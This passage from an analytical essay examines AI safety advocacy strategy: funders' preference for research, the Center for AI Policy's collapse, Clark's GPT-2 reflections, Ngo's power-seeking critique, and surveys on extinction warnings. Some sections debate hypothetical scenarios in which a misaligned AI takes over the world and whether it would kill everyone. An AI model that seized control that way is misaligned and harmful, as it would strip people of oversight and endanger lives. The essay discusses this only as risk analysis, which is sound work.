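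MIRI and Open Philanthropy then moved in opposite directions. MIRI turned from research to politics in 2023, when interest in Washington was growing. Berger saw officials losing interest in 2024 while technical research became more productive, so he wanted to spend more on research. They differed partly because of timing, but mostly because MIRI thinks nobody can solve alignment in time, whereas Berger expects the most likely results of AI progress to be "profoundly positive".

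By 2026 Coefficient Giving was making grants much faster. The head of its AI grantmaking wrote that people who had taken the early arrival of powerful AI seriously were "looking increasingly correct". A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the investigator. In August alone the organisation committed $352 million to AI safety, more than twice its total for 2024. It presented these changes as a response to urgency and expressed no regret about its past political caution.

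### A lobbying group runs out of money

The most detailed criticism of the funders came from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which several of them had declined to support. CAIP started in Washington in June 2023 with four volunteers. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, its founders promised to tell policymakers explicitly that the risk of extinction was the reason for their proposals. As a 501(c)(4) organisation, CAIP could lobby freely.

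CAIP wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and to set up a small office that could block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator who became its director, did not ask for a pause. He had found that congressional staff reacted to that idea with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting.

Green-Lowe raised money easily in 2024. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour call. He needed about eighty hours to find a new employee but only about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary, so he hired as fast as he could.

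In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker, all turned it down, as did MIRI. By May CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month for its ten staff and other costs. It had stopped operating by the end of June.

As the money ran out, Green-Lowe published a seven-essay series, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). He argued that funders paid for too much research on how to govern AI and too little work to get the resulting ideas adopted. He thought the early emphasis on abstract research had been right, because a new field needs it first, but he objected that funders had not changed course once that work was largely done. In his view, Congress was alarmed enough to act in spring 2023, but the safety movement had no concrete policy to offer and no network of advocates to support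 one.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He sorted people by job title, using organisations' websites and staff members' LinkedIn profiles. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and lobbyists and communications directors as advocates. He divided managers' time between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors, people working on technical alignment, and organisations that mainly recruit or raise money for the field.

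This gave him the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one. He also left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to one.

Job titles are a crude guide, since many researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by supposing that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective per hour as a professional advocate. The ratio would still be almost three to one. He kept the list of names private, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified people. But even if he misclassified a few dozen, researchers would still clearly outnumber advocates.

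Green-Lowe thought there should be more advocates than researchers. He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but if there are only two people on the site, both should probably be building. A policy paper changes nothing until someone turns it into a draft law, an advocate takes the draft to Congress and Congress passes it. He argued that with so few advocates, most papers would never get that far. He listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had worked out in detail or promoted.

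He also thought many officials needed basic information more than new research. Staff in at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover employees of AI companies. The director of one district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre was.

His comparison with surveyors undervalues research in one respect. A survey is useful for only one site, but officials, companies and foreign governments can all use the same policy paper, sometimes years later. CAIP's own lobbyists also needed research. Two of them covered all 535 members of Congress, and Green-Lowe said they couldn't work effectively without a public policy expert and a technical expert to support them. But that is still one expert per lobbyist rather than three or four.

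A reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* defended technical research, arguing that if researchers solved alignment cheaply enough, AI companies would adopt the solution without being forced to. The reader thought this was a better bet than trying to out-lobby an industry that would soon be raising hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about technical research and was comparing advocacy only with governance research. The reader then agreed with him. Green-Lowe's argument therefore doesn't count against most of Coefficient Giving's recent growth, which has been in technical work.

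### Who chooses the grants?

Green-Lowe suspected that funders favoured research because most of their staff had been researchers. He examined the public profiles of people who choose AI safety grants at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Only one person clearly had several years' experience of political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with a little experience as 15% of an expert each, for a total of about five advocacy experts. By a similar method, he counted nineteen researchers.

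This shows that the funders had few staff with political experience, but not that they made bad decisions as a result. People with that experience might have been even less impressed by CAIP. Most of the funders also consulted outsiders, although Green-Lowe thought that some of these advisers were too junior and that funders could easily ignore them.

Green-Lowe also complained that the funders had no clear way of comparing projects. He had once helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored every application against published criteria. Open Philanthropy also publishes criteria, but it weighs them by overall judgement, and its letter rejecting CAIP contained no scores. He said he couldn't tell how many meetings, press mentions or changes to bills would have been enough.

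A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on judgement. Green-Lowe concluded that if funders couldn't estimate even the rough size of a project's effect, they should support every plausible advocacy group. That doesn't follow, because funders who can't measure the benefits can't be sure that advocacy is the best use of the money. But he reasonably asked for clearer criteria, which would help researchers as much as advocates.

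One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the small share of money going to advocacy a little suspicious, because Moskovitz and Karnofsky would gain if certain AI companies did well, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. The reader thought both men were sincere and suspected that any bias came from funders hiring people who already shared their view of the companies. Another person pointed out that most other big grant-makers had also declined to fund CAIP, so such ties can't be the whole explanation.

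### How good was CAIP?

CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff in about two years. It persuaded three offices to strengthen their draft bills, but none of those bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He also saw CAIP's work as preparation for a crisis, when lawmakers would want a plan from people they already knew. The strategy is sensible, but it makes it hard for a funder to tell a group that is quietly preparing from one that isn't achieving much.

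The former CAIP employee who estimated spending on advocacy wrote that "we don't really know" how much difference CAIP made. It had probably hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. The employee began writing believing that funders were broadly against advocacy, but changed their mind after talking to people who knew the funders. Most funders seemed willing to support advocacy but set a standard so high that few groups could meet it.

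One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, thought political advocacy in general was unpromising. Another manager there worried that CAIP blurred the difference between unreliable AI and AI that could kill everyone, and that it would sacrifice honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed to recent articles in which CAIP had openly discussed the risk to humanity's survival. The second manager feared that CAIP might be too soft, which is almost the reverse of Berger's worry about advocates going too far.

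When CAIP appealed to the public for money, one reader donated $10,000 after deciding that this was probably the best use of extra funds in AI safety. Another warned that small donors should be wary of a group that every major funder had rejected. This is sound advice for donors, because funders often have private information about a group and good reasons not to publish their criticism. But it also leads outsiders to assume that every rejection had a good reason, which makes funders' mistakes hard to detect.

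CAIP's closure is therefore weak evidence for Green-Lowe's broader charge. CAIP may have been a flawed group in a field that still had too few advocates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it more than once, so not every large donor neglected it.

### Tax, parties and reputation

When Open Philanthropy declined to fund CAIP, it said it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. Gifts to them are more sensitive and get less favourable tax treatment, so fewer donors are willing to give. It added that several other advocacy groups were doing great work and that there wasn't enough money for all of them. It praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills.

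Tax rules did make it harder to fund a 501(c)(4). Donors lose the tax deduction, and many foundations, company matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for charity) can't give to one at all. Manifund, a charity that passes on donations, would commit only $50,000 to CAIP at first because it could send only a limited amount to 501(c)(4)s. CAIP thought an ordinary charity could do about 40% of its work and tried to set one up. While it waited for the tax authorities to approve the new charity, it couldn't receive money that a private donor had promised.

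Funders also fear making AI safety a partisan cause. In the comments on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one reader said this had already happened. Advocates had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and when it adopted some of them, Republicans turned against ideas they had been fairly neutral about. Green-Lowe thought this opposition was weaker than it looked, since Republican staff were still willing to discuss catastrophic risks with him in 2025. He blamed advocates for relying on a presidential order, which needs no support from the other party. The reader defended the order because it had drawn attention to safety tests and nobody expected Congress to act soon.

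On either account, the harm came from the kind of quiet work with officials that cautious funders tend to prefer. Avoiding public campaigns did not keep AI safety out of party politics. An organisation that wants to avoid partisanship has to pay people to find allies in both parties.

Some groups also worried about their reputations. Green-Lowe kept his list of researchers and advocates private partly because several organisations wanted to look like mainstream think tanks, or feared attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He considered this disguise self-defeating, because officials who were fooled by it would have no special reason to call these groups in an AI emergency, and officials who saw through it wouldn't trust them.

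Another reason for caution is that a bad campaign can do lasting damage. It can divide the parties or help pass a flawed law that Congress never repeals, whereas a useless research paper mostly wastes money. The former CAIP employee accepted that this risk justified a higher standard for advocacy, but thought the existing standard was too high because AI was entering politics whether or not safety groups took part.

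### Money for politics since 2025

Funders began hiring people who knew politics. In March 2025 Berger said Open Philanthropy would soon have a director of government relations. In April, shortly after rejecting CAIP, it hired someone whom Green-Lowe recognised as a genuine political expert. By 2026 it had recruited Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Longview also advertised for a specialist in US AI policy. *Join 2000 People Donating Through the ECF*, an appeal for one of its funds, lists US policy advocacy among the underfunded areas Longview supported in 2025.

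Some campaigning groups did receive large grants. On Open Philanthropy's advice, Good Ventures gave a significant sum to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had the biggest AI policy team of any advocacy group in Washington. The public grant list in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes a grant to Good Ancestors Policy for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, among many grants for research and training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the large funder most willing to back lobbying, supported several 501(c)(4) groups, including Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. But it was becoming more careful, and in 2025 it told applicants that it would limit such grants.

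Research still received the largest sums. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant to that point, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That is a hundred times what CAIP needed for a year and twenty times MIRI's planned budget for 2026. Coefficient Giving also highlighted more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Technical research needs expensive computing power, so advocates could have an equal chance with less money. Even so, the grants Coefficient Giving highlighted suggest that it was still prioritising research.

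Individual donors can fill some of the gap, because they don't face the restrictions that foundations do. Transformer reported that "countless posts" on LessWrong discussed the benefits of political giving. The former CAIP employee encouraged people to give to advocacy groups and their linked political action committees, which spend money on elections. The employee thought such gifts would show members of Congress that some voters cared about AI safety.

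CAIP had already made a small attempt to influence elections by endorsing two candidates for Congress who promised to make AI safety a priority. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies to ask whether they had kept their voluntary security promises. His letter repeated some of the wording of a questionnaire CAIP had sent to candidates.

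## The case for restraint and against the new advocacy

Green-Lowe thought AI safety had too few advocates. Others in the field think it already has too much of the wrong kind of advocacy, or that the early caution was mostly sensible. Some of them expect superintelligence to be very dangerous and dislike only the way MIRI campaigns against it, so evidence that blunt warnings work might win them over. Others think MIRI greatly exaggerates the danger. Such evidence would only worry them, because a campaign for a mistaken policy does more harm if it is persuasive.

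### The GPT-2 alarm

In 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear that people would misuse it. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at OpenAI at the time. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) compared the company's predictions with what had happened.

OpenAI had warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Clark found that all of this had happened, but mostly years later with much better models, and with less damage than he had expected. Filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed, was probably the most disruptive use.

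He thought he and his colleagues had got the timing wrong partly because they imagined what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model. Few organisations had OpenAI's skills, and misuse spread only when products like ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. They had also run too few experiments. They compared machine-written news with real news, for example, but did not test the claim about impersonation.

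Clark concluded that people who understand a technology may foresee its effects but are bad at judging their timing, scale and severity. Such errors matter a great deal if they use the forecast to justify a law today.

The episode doesn't clearly show that OpenAI was wrong to be careful. Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI later suggested its fears had been overblown, and that its former policy lead, Miles Brundage, objected to this version of events. The company released a partial version of GPT-2 first and the full model months later. This precaution had little downside, and it wasn't a mistake just because nothing went wrong.

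GPT-2 is also an imperfect comparison for MIRI's warning. OpenAI was worried about a model it had already built, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are warning about future systems and mostly avoid giving dates, so a run of harmless models can't discredit them in the same way. But an official who hears the warning for ten years without seeing a disaster may still stop listening.

### Do warnings provoke their opponents?

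Clark also believed that OpenAI's caution had backfired. After the company broke with the custom of publishing everything, some other researchers built and released similar models, such as Salesforce's CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover. He suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong.

No one could have contained the technology for long, either. Training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019, by one public estimate, and about $250 in 2024, by Clark's rough calculation.

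He drew lessons from this for the policy debates of 2024. He had become uneasy about several popular proposals, including licences for AI developers and a temporary worldwide shutdown of AI development. He argued that governments seldom give back power, so whatever they receive today is the least they will have in future. He also thought that people who believe they are fighting for the human race tend not to notice how unreasonable they sound to everyone else, and that they mobilise opponents as well as supporters. He preferred a few measures that would be useful however AI turned out, above all having governments monitor what AI systems can do.

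Clark's evidence for a backlash is fairly weak, because GPT-2 was an exciting result and researchers copy those anyway. His point about cost is better, but it applies to a model of fixed ability, while MIRI wants to stop companies from building more capable ones.

A reader of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy objected that a ban on training runs larger than the current record would not even double the time available, because training methods were improving at least as fast as computing power was growing, and researchers could develop better methods with small experiments. Someone at MIRI replied that officials who really understood the danger could adapt the rules as conditions changed, and that even a little extra time might help people find ways to enhance human intelligence.

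As for how unpopular the ideas are, the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. But people can want safety rules without wanting a worldwide shutdown, so Clark had a point about the shutdown.

A halt would stop Clark's company from building its next model, so there is reason to read his objections with some care. But he presented them tentatively. He wrote that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, and that he wasn't sure anyone had worked out how much freedom people would lose as a result.

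Two issues later, in *Import AI 377*, Clark congratulated MIRI on stating its goal so clearly. He thought many people in AI policy were overconfident about things they hadn't considered carefully, but he exempted MIRI, whose staff had spent decades on the subject and reached a coherent position.

### Power and legitimacy

While Clark worried about giving power to governments, Richard Ngo, who was working at OpenAI in 2024, worried about the power that safety advocates were gathering for themselves. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence inside governments and companies, favours people who share its concerns when giving out jobs and grants, tries to keep some research and models secret,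 and recruits students.

Ngo accepted that nobody can achieve much without some of this. But he thought the AI safety community went further than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their results, feel an urgent responsibility for the outcome and focus on elites.

Outsiders can't see people's motives, so they look at who would gain power. Ngo thought this explained much of the hostility the community had met. People attacked companies for withholding models and billionaires for funding the field, journalists looked for conspiracies, and a movement formed to promote open-source AI. He expected the hostility to get worse as more people realised that controlling AI was a kind of power. Some who were extremely good at power struggles would join in, making it harder to carry out plans that depended on winning them.

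He suggested that safety advocates do more work that others could accept as legitimate, such as informing the public and designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also suggested they care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. Above all, he thought advocates should stop believing it was their job to *ensure* that things go well, because that belief leads people to try to control everyone else.

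This argument is awkward for defenders of the old restraint. Flynn's advice in 2017 was to gain positions of influence and wait, the sort of strategy that Ngo says makes outsiders suspicious. MIRI's campaign does better by this standard, since anyone can read what MIRI wants and argue against it. But in the discussion below his essay, Ngo described MIRI as an advocacy group for policies that would strongly centralise power, and a worldwide halt does require someone with the authority to stop everyone else.

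Readers pointed out that Ngo's employer was seeking more power than any company in history. One said that much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from gaining power. Ngo had already written that he left companies out because everyone expects them to seek power.

Another reader made the stronger objection that asking a government to restrict AI gives hardly any power to the person who asks. Ngo thought this argument wouldn't help much, because opponents can't check who would really benefit. He may be right about how people react. But almost any rule gives somebody power, so a movement that wanted to completely avoid the charge of seeking power would have very little it could ask for.

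Ngo has since become less conciliatory. In a comment on LessWrong, he wrote that the community couldn't reliably improve the world until it became much better at dealing with adversaries. He thought the most important lesson of the past decade was how AI companies had captured "AI safety". He now wants people to "call a spade a spade" when they discuss those companies. This brings him closer to MIRI's way of speaking, though not necessarily to its policies.

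### A movement that nobody controls

Ngo advised informing the public, but a reader who looked back at his essay thought he had greatly underestimated political division. The reader argued that American voters are so thoroughly divided into two camps that any prominent issue will split them, however politely its advocates behave. Advocates need AI safety to be prominent if they want laws, but if the reader is right, that prominence will also cause partisan conflict.

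Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, thinks advocates should not try to create a popular movement at all. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he predicted that safety advocates were about to make the policy debate worse. They had won little recently and saw no obvious way forward, so they hoped that an organised public would put pressure on politicians. He thought they were "summoning spirits" they could not control.

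He also considers the issue a poor fit for a broad coalition, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* The article describes Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses in their contracts, residents protesting against data centres, and researchers publishing reports on the singularity, but these groups have little to do with one another. If they united, they might win protection for writers' jobs without changing the race to superintelligence.

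The best reply, made in a later Transformer article, is that a broader base of support could be the only way for safety advocates to get what they want. The article also shows how easily a movement can lose control of its image. In March 2026 people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's office, but AI-generated coverage pictured a woman screaming in front of a banner about saving jobs.

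Leicht's warning is of limited use because advocates can't decide whether the public gets angry about AI. People who lose work to AI will probably organise whatever safety groups do. The groups can choose only whether to build a relationship with these people beforehand and whether to join them once they organise.

### Did the warnings create the companies?

Anyone who says that superintelligence could take over the world is also saying that it would be enormously powerful, and some listeners may decide to build it for that reason.

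In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the subject seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at MIRI's Singularity Summit in 2010. Peter Thiel, who helped fund the summit, became one of the company's first investors. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, when he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in 2015 he helped found OpenAI. Altman, another of OpenAI's founders, had also praised the book. Several of Anthropic's founders had long-standing ties to effective altruism. In his 2024 essay, Ngo wrote that safety advocates had been involved in founding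 three leading AGI companies.

Yudkowsky has written on Twitter that nothing else Musk has done could make up for the harm OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival. He blamed Musk for wrecking an early spirit of cooperation and turning AI into a contest over who would own it. On this account, the fault lies with how Musk responded to the danger, not with the people who told him about it.

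Altman may have enjoyed crediting his best-known critic, but the events he mentioned make some influence very likely. They don't show that the companies would never have existed without it. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI when they sought funding. University researchers and Google produced many of the technical advances behind ChatGPT, and any large technology company would have had commercial reasons to use them. The warnings may have brought the race forward by some years, or added competitors to it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a stronger criticism of the field than the complaint that it had achieved nothing, but admitted they hadn't studied the history closely enough to judge.

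Even if the accusation is true, it only weakly supports the old restraint. The future founders heard about superintelligence through the narrow outreach that cautious groups preferred: a specialist conference, a scholarly book and a small circle of enthusiasts. Those groups also told talented listeners that whoever built AI safely first would save the world, so it is unsurprising that some of them started companies. Campaigners for a halt tell listeners to do something else, and most people couldn't start an AI company even if they wanted to.

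A president who hears about superintelligence may believe that it would be powerful but not that humans could lose control of it. That president would have a reason to race. Flynn warned of this danger in 2017, and a blunt public campaign doesn't remove it.

### Is MIRI too sure of itself?

The longest critical comment on MIRI's communications strategy came from Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize founders' attack on the book. He said several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused, while his own estimate was below 20%. He complained that in twenty years MIRI had made no major prediction about AI that events had confirmed, and he didn't see what could justify such confidence.

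MIRI's defenders often reply that outcomes can be easier to predict than the steps towards them. For example, anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human at chess, even though nobody can predict its moves. Barnett thought this example assumed too much because it treats humanity as one player and AI as another, with everything at stake in a single game. Another critic added that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where it will appear before impact.

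Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose views resemble a milder version of MIRI's, gave a better answer. He thought that MIRI's theory and the more optimistic ones predict much the same events until it is nearly too late. If so, the lack of early tests is a problem for both sides. He still thought MIRI was worse at making concrete forecasts than some others in the field, including Barnett and himself.

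Kokotajlo's answer shows that MIRI could be right, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 80%, because someone with no evidence to distinguish between two theories should usually be less sure of either.

Barnett disagreed with MIRI about much more than the number, so gentler wording would not have satisfied him. He expected people to hand control to AIs gradually, much as parents hand it to their children, and thought researchers could not solve the resulting problems in advance during a pause. He also thought delay would lead to more deaths, since he expected AI to bring great advances in health and wealth, without which most people alive today would die. He feared, too, that enforcing a worldwide pause would concentrate power so much that it might increase the danger.

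### Does "everyone" mean everyone?

Ryan Greenblatt, who works full-time on reducing the risk from AI, objected more narrowly that MIRI hadn't shown that an AI that took over the world would kill every human. It might care about people very slightly, or it might spare them strategically, as part of a kind of bargain with other powerful beings. Keeping people alive could take less than a millionth of its resources, so even a weak reason might be enough.

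The participants in this discussion gave estimates that depend on different assumptions:

| Whose estimate | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Several MIRI staff, as Barnett described their view | Over 80% chance of extinction this century | No worldwide pause |
| Barnett | 10–20% chance of extinction this century, about 1% within five years | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | Under 50% chance of literal extinction, over 50% chance of something comparably bad | None stated |
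| Greenblatt | 20% chance of extinction, 50% chance that over a billion people die or suffer something as bad | A misaligned AI has already taken full control |

Greenblatt wanted MIRI either to defend the word "everyone" properly or to say that AI would kill a large fraction of humanity. When someone suggested the phrase "violently take over the world", Duleba replied that it sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which humans can still band together and win. She accepted that a longer document might discuss the stranger possibilities, but didn't think they were a good way to spend "weirdness points". A reader noticed that she had rejected this kind of calculation in the strategy.

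One of her colleagues said they wouldn't feel comfortable announcing that AI was going to kill everyone if they thought there was even a 10% chance that some people would be allowed a small future. They thought the chance was far lower than that. If MIRI changed its mind, they wanted it to change its message too, even if that made the message less forceful.

People at MIRI who believe the slogan are therefore being honest when they use it. Whether literally everyone would die may also make little practical difference, because a 50% chance that a billion people die would be reason enough for drastic precautions. But MIRI has built its campaign on a reputation for accuracy, and "everyone" is one of the hardest parts of its case to defend. Greenblatt warned that people who would otherwise be allies would have to keep their distance.

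### Beginners in politics

Another reader asked why MIRI expected bluntness to work better than the careful approach that people with experience in Washington recommend. Duleba repeated that audiences see through political speech. The reader replied that the experts presumably know this too, and still advise caution. Someone defending MIRI's position said that the experts' advice suits a campaign with years to build connections, whereas AI requires several countries to take unusually drastic action very quickly.

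Their underlying disagreement was about how badly things were going. The reader expected AI to develop more slowly and was less pessimistic, and so disliked strategies that could go very well or very badly. MIRI's staff mostly expected to die. Such a gamble is sensible only if you expect to fail without it, and some other safety groups don't. If MIRI's gamble damages the whole field's reputation, those groups will be harmed too, without having agreed to the risk.

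The harshest critic predicted that the public would treat MIRI like any other doomsday cult. The critic thought ordinary people cared about their jobs, copyright, privacy and bad AI content, and that MIRI should at least connect its argument to those concerns. The critic also saw no compelling evidence for even a 1% chance of catastrophe from systems based on language models.

Some evidence pointed the other way. A member of a United Nations advisory body on AI said the body's interim report would recommend maintaining "off-switches", and thanked MIRI for widening the debate. But the off switch was MIRI's modest request, and the same member noted that the rest of the report assumed AI would not be a big deal any time soon.

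### What would count as success?

In 2024, a reader asked Duleba what a really good result would look like by the end of the year, and what would make MIRI rethink its approach. She first replied that the only concrete measure that really mattered was whether humanity survived. She also declined to announce targets, because she thought people were less likely to finish big projects if they publicly announced a deadline.

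When pressed, she gave some looser tests. She wanted new writers who could speak for MIRI without getting important things wrong, much faster production, enough staff to answer more journalists, and strong interest in the new website. Probably most important, she hoped to hear from allies that MIRI's materials had helped them in conversations about policy. Failure would mean that the same few people were still delaying everything, that the book had stalled, or that nobody visited the website.

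By Duleba's tests, the first year was poor and the second, when the book came out, was much better. However, most of those tests measure how well MIRI makes and distributes its material, and a group could pass nearly all of them without changing any votes.

MIRI's track record came up again during the 2025 fundraiser, when a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked which past projects had succeeded, which had failed for good reasons, what they had cost and what they showed about MIRI's ability to carry out new ones. The reader pointed out that other charities with unusual projects manage to answer such questions. A MIRI employee considered the book and the earlier work on the theory of agents clear successes, and thought the large research effort of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. MIRI wanted to stay free to try odd things with a small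 chance of working, and the employee accepted that donors who wanted measurable results should give it less.

That is a fair description of a high-risk project, but it does little to help outsiders tell a good gamble from a bad one. In its fundraising post, MIRI (2025) said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. It reported that members of Congress had called the book valuable to their thinking and that news coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, but that it still didn't know how much of this would lead to action. Two years after it began to favour advocacy, MIRI was still planning to hire someone to measure which of its arguments worked.

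### The pull away from technical work

One commenter feared that MIRI's 2024 change of strategy would drive people away from technical research. The commenter also expected MIRI to gain little political influence in return, because the people applauding the change probably had no power to bring about a treaty.

MIRI may well have discouraged some people from technical work, but the field as a whole has not moved away from it, as Coefficient Giving's fast-growing budget for such work suggests. A discouraged researcher is now fairly easy to replace in the kinds of work this budget funds. The loss would be greater in the foundational mathematics MIRI used to do, because AI companies have less commercial reason to fund it and few other organisations ever specialised in it.

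## Whether blunt warnings persuade the public and officials

Soares thinks officials respond better to a frank warning about extinction, while his critics think such warnings make the speaker less credible. An experiment could help settle this. Researchers would randomly assign people to hear either a blunt warning or a milder one, then ask both groups how likely they thought extinction was, whether they trusted the speaker and whether they supported a halt. They would repeat the questions some months later. So far researchers have carried out only parts of such a test.

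### Asking people before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise public awareness of the danger, tested seven news items in April 2023, including Yudkowsky's TIME article. It recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and gave each item to 50 of them. Before and after seeing their item, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction in that time, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

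| News item | Gave AI more weight in the list | Rise in average estimate | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI from "going rogue" | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | – | 4 points | 1.3 |
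| Fox News video | about 30% | 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | 4 points | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's article, which proposed airstrikes on rogue data centres, was by far the most extreme of the seven. It still persuaded its readers about as much as two professors who wanted only a pause did. That counts against the idea that readers dismiss warnings that sound too extreme.

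The evidence is thin, though. With 50 readers per item, the gap between 48% and 52% is two people. Every item was about serious danger from AI, so the study can't compare extinction with a milder subject. It also had no control group, and people who answer the same questions twice within minutes can guess what result the researchers want. A reader of Georgiadis's *Paper Summary*, which describes the observatory's first study of this kind, warned that Prolific's users are well educated and liberal, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

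The outlet may also have mattered more than the wording. More than 80% of participants had some trust in TIME, CNN, CNBC or The Economist, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. Yudkowsky's article may have gained some credibility from appearing in TIME.

A pilot study by Noah Wilson used a gentler text, a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. So a mild introduction can also produce large changes of this kind, which suggests that before-and-after surveys are better for detecting a response than for comparing approaches.

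### The Harvard talk

In March 2026 Soares presented the book at Harvard, in an event moderated by Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what attendees thought when they arrived and when they left.

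The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but most people didn't change their answer. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

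The changes depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One person had heard nothing about the subject before. MIRI wrote in its newsletter that the talk had "made waves", which seems fair for newcomers. The experts' answers are harder to interpret. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the objections, such as the possibility that systems trained on human writing are easier to align. But only two experts changed their answers.

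Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and the paper acknowledges its other weaknesses. People who go to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlikely to find the idea ridiculous, and 93% of this audience agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Their estimates of the risk were also far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The talk therefore can't show whether bluntness makes a speaker less credible to a sceptical audience. Nobody asked the listeners whether they wanted a halt.

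### Extinction compared with other messages

The largest randomised experiments compare headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. Its three experiments, run in 2024, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the texts in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in tone from affecting the results.

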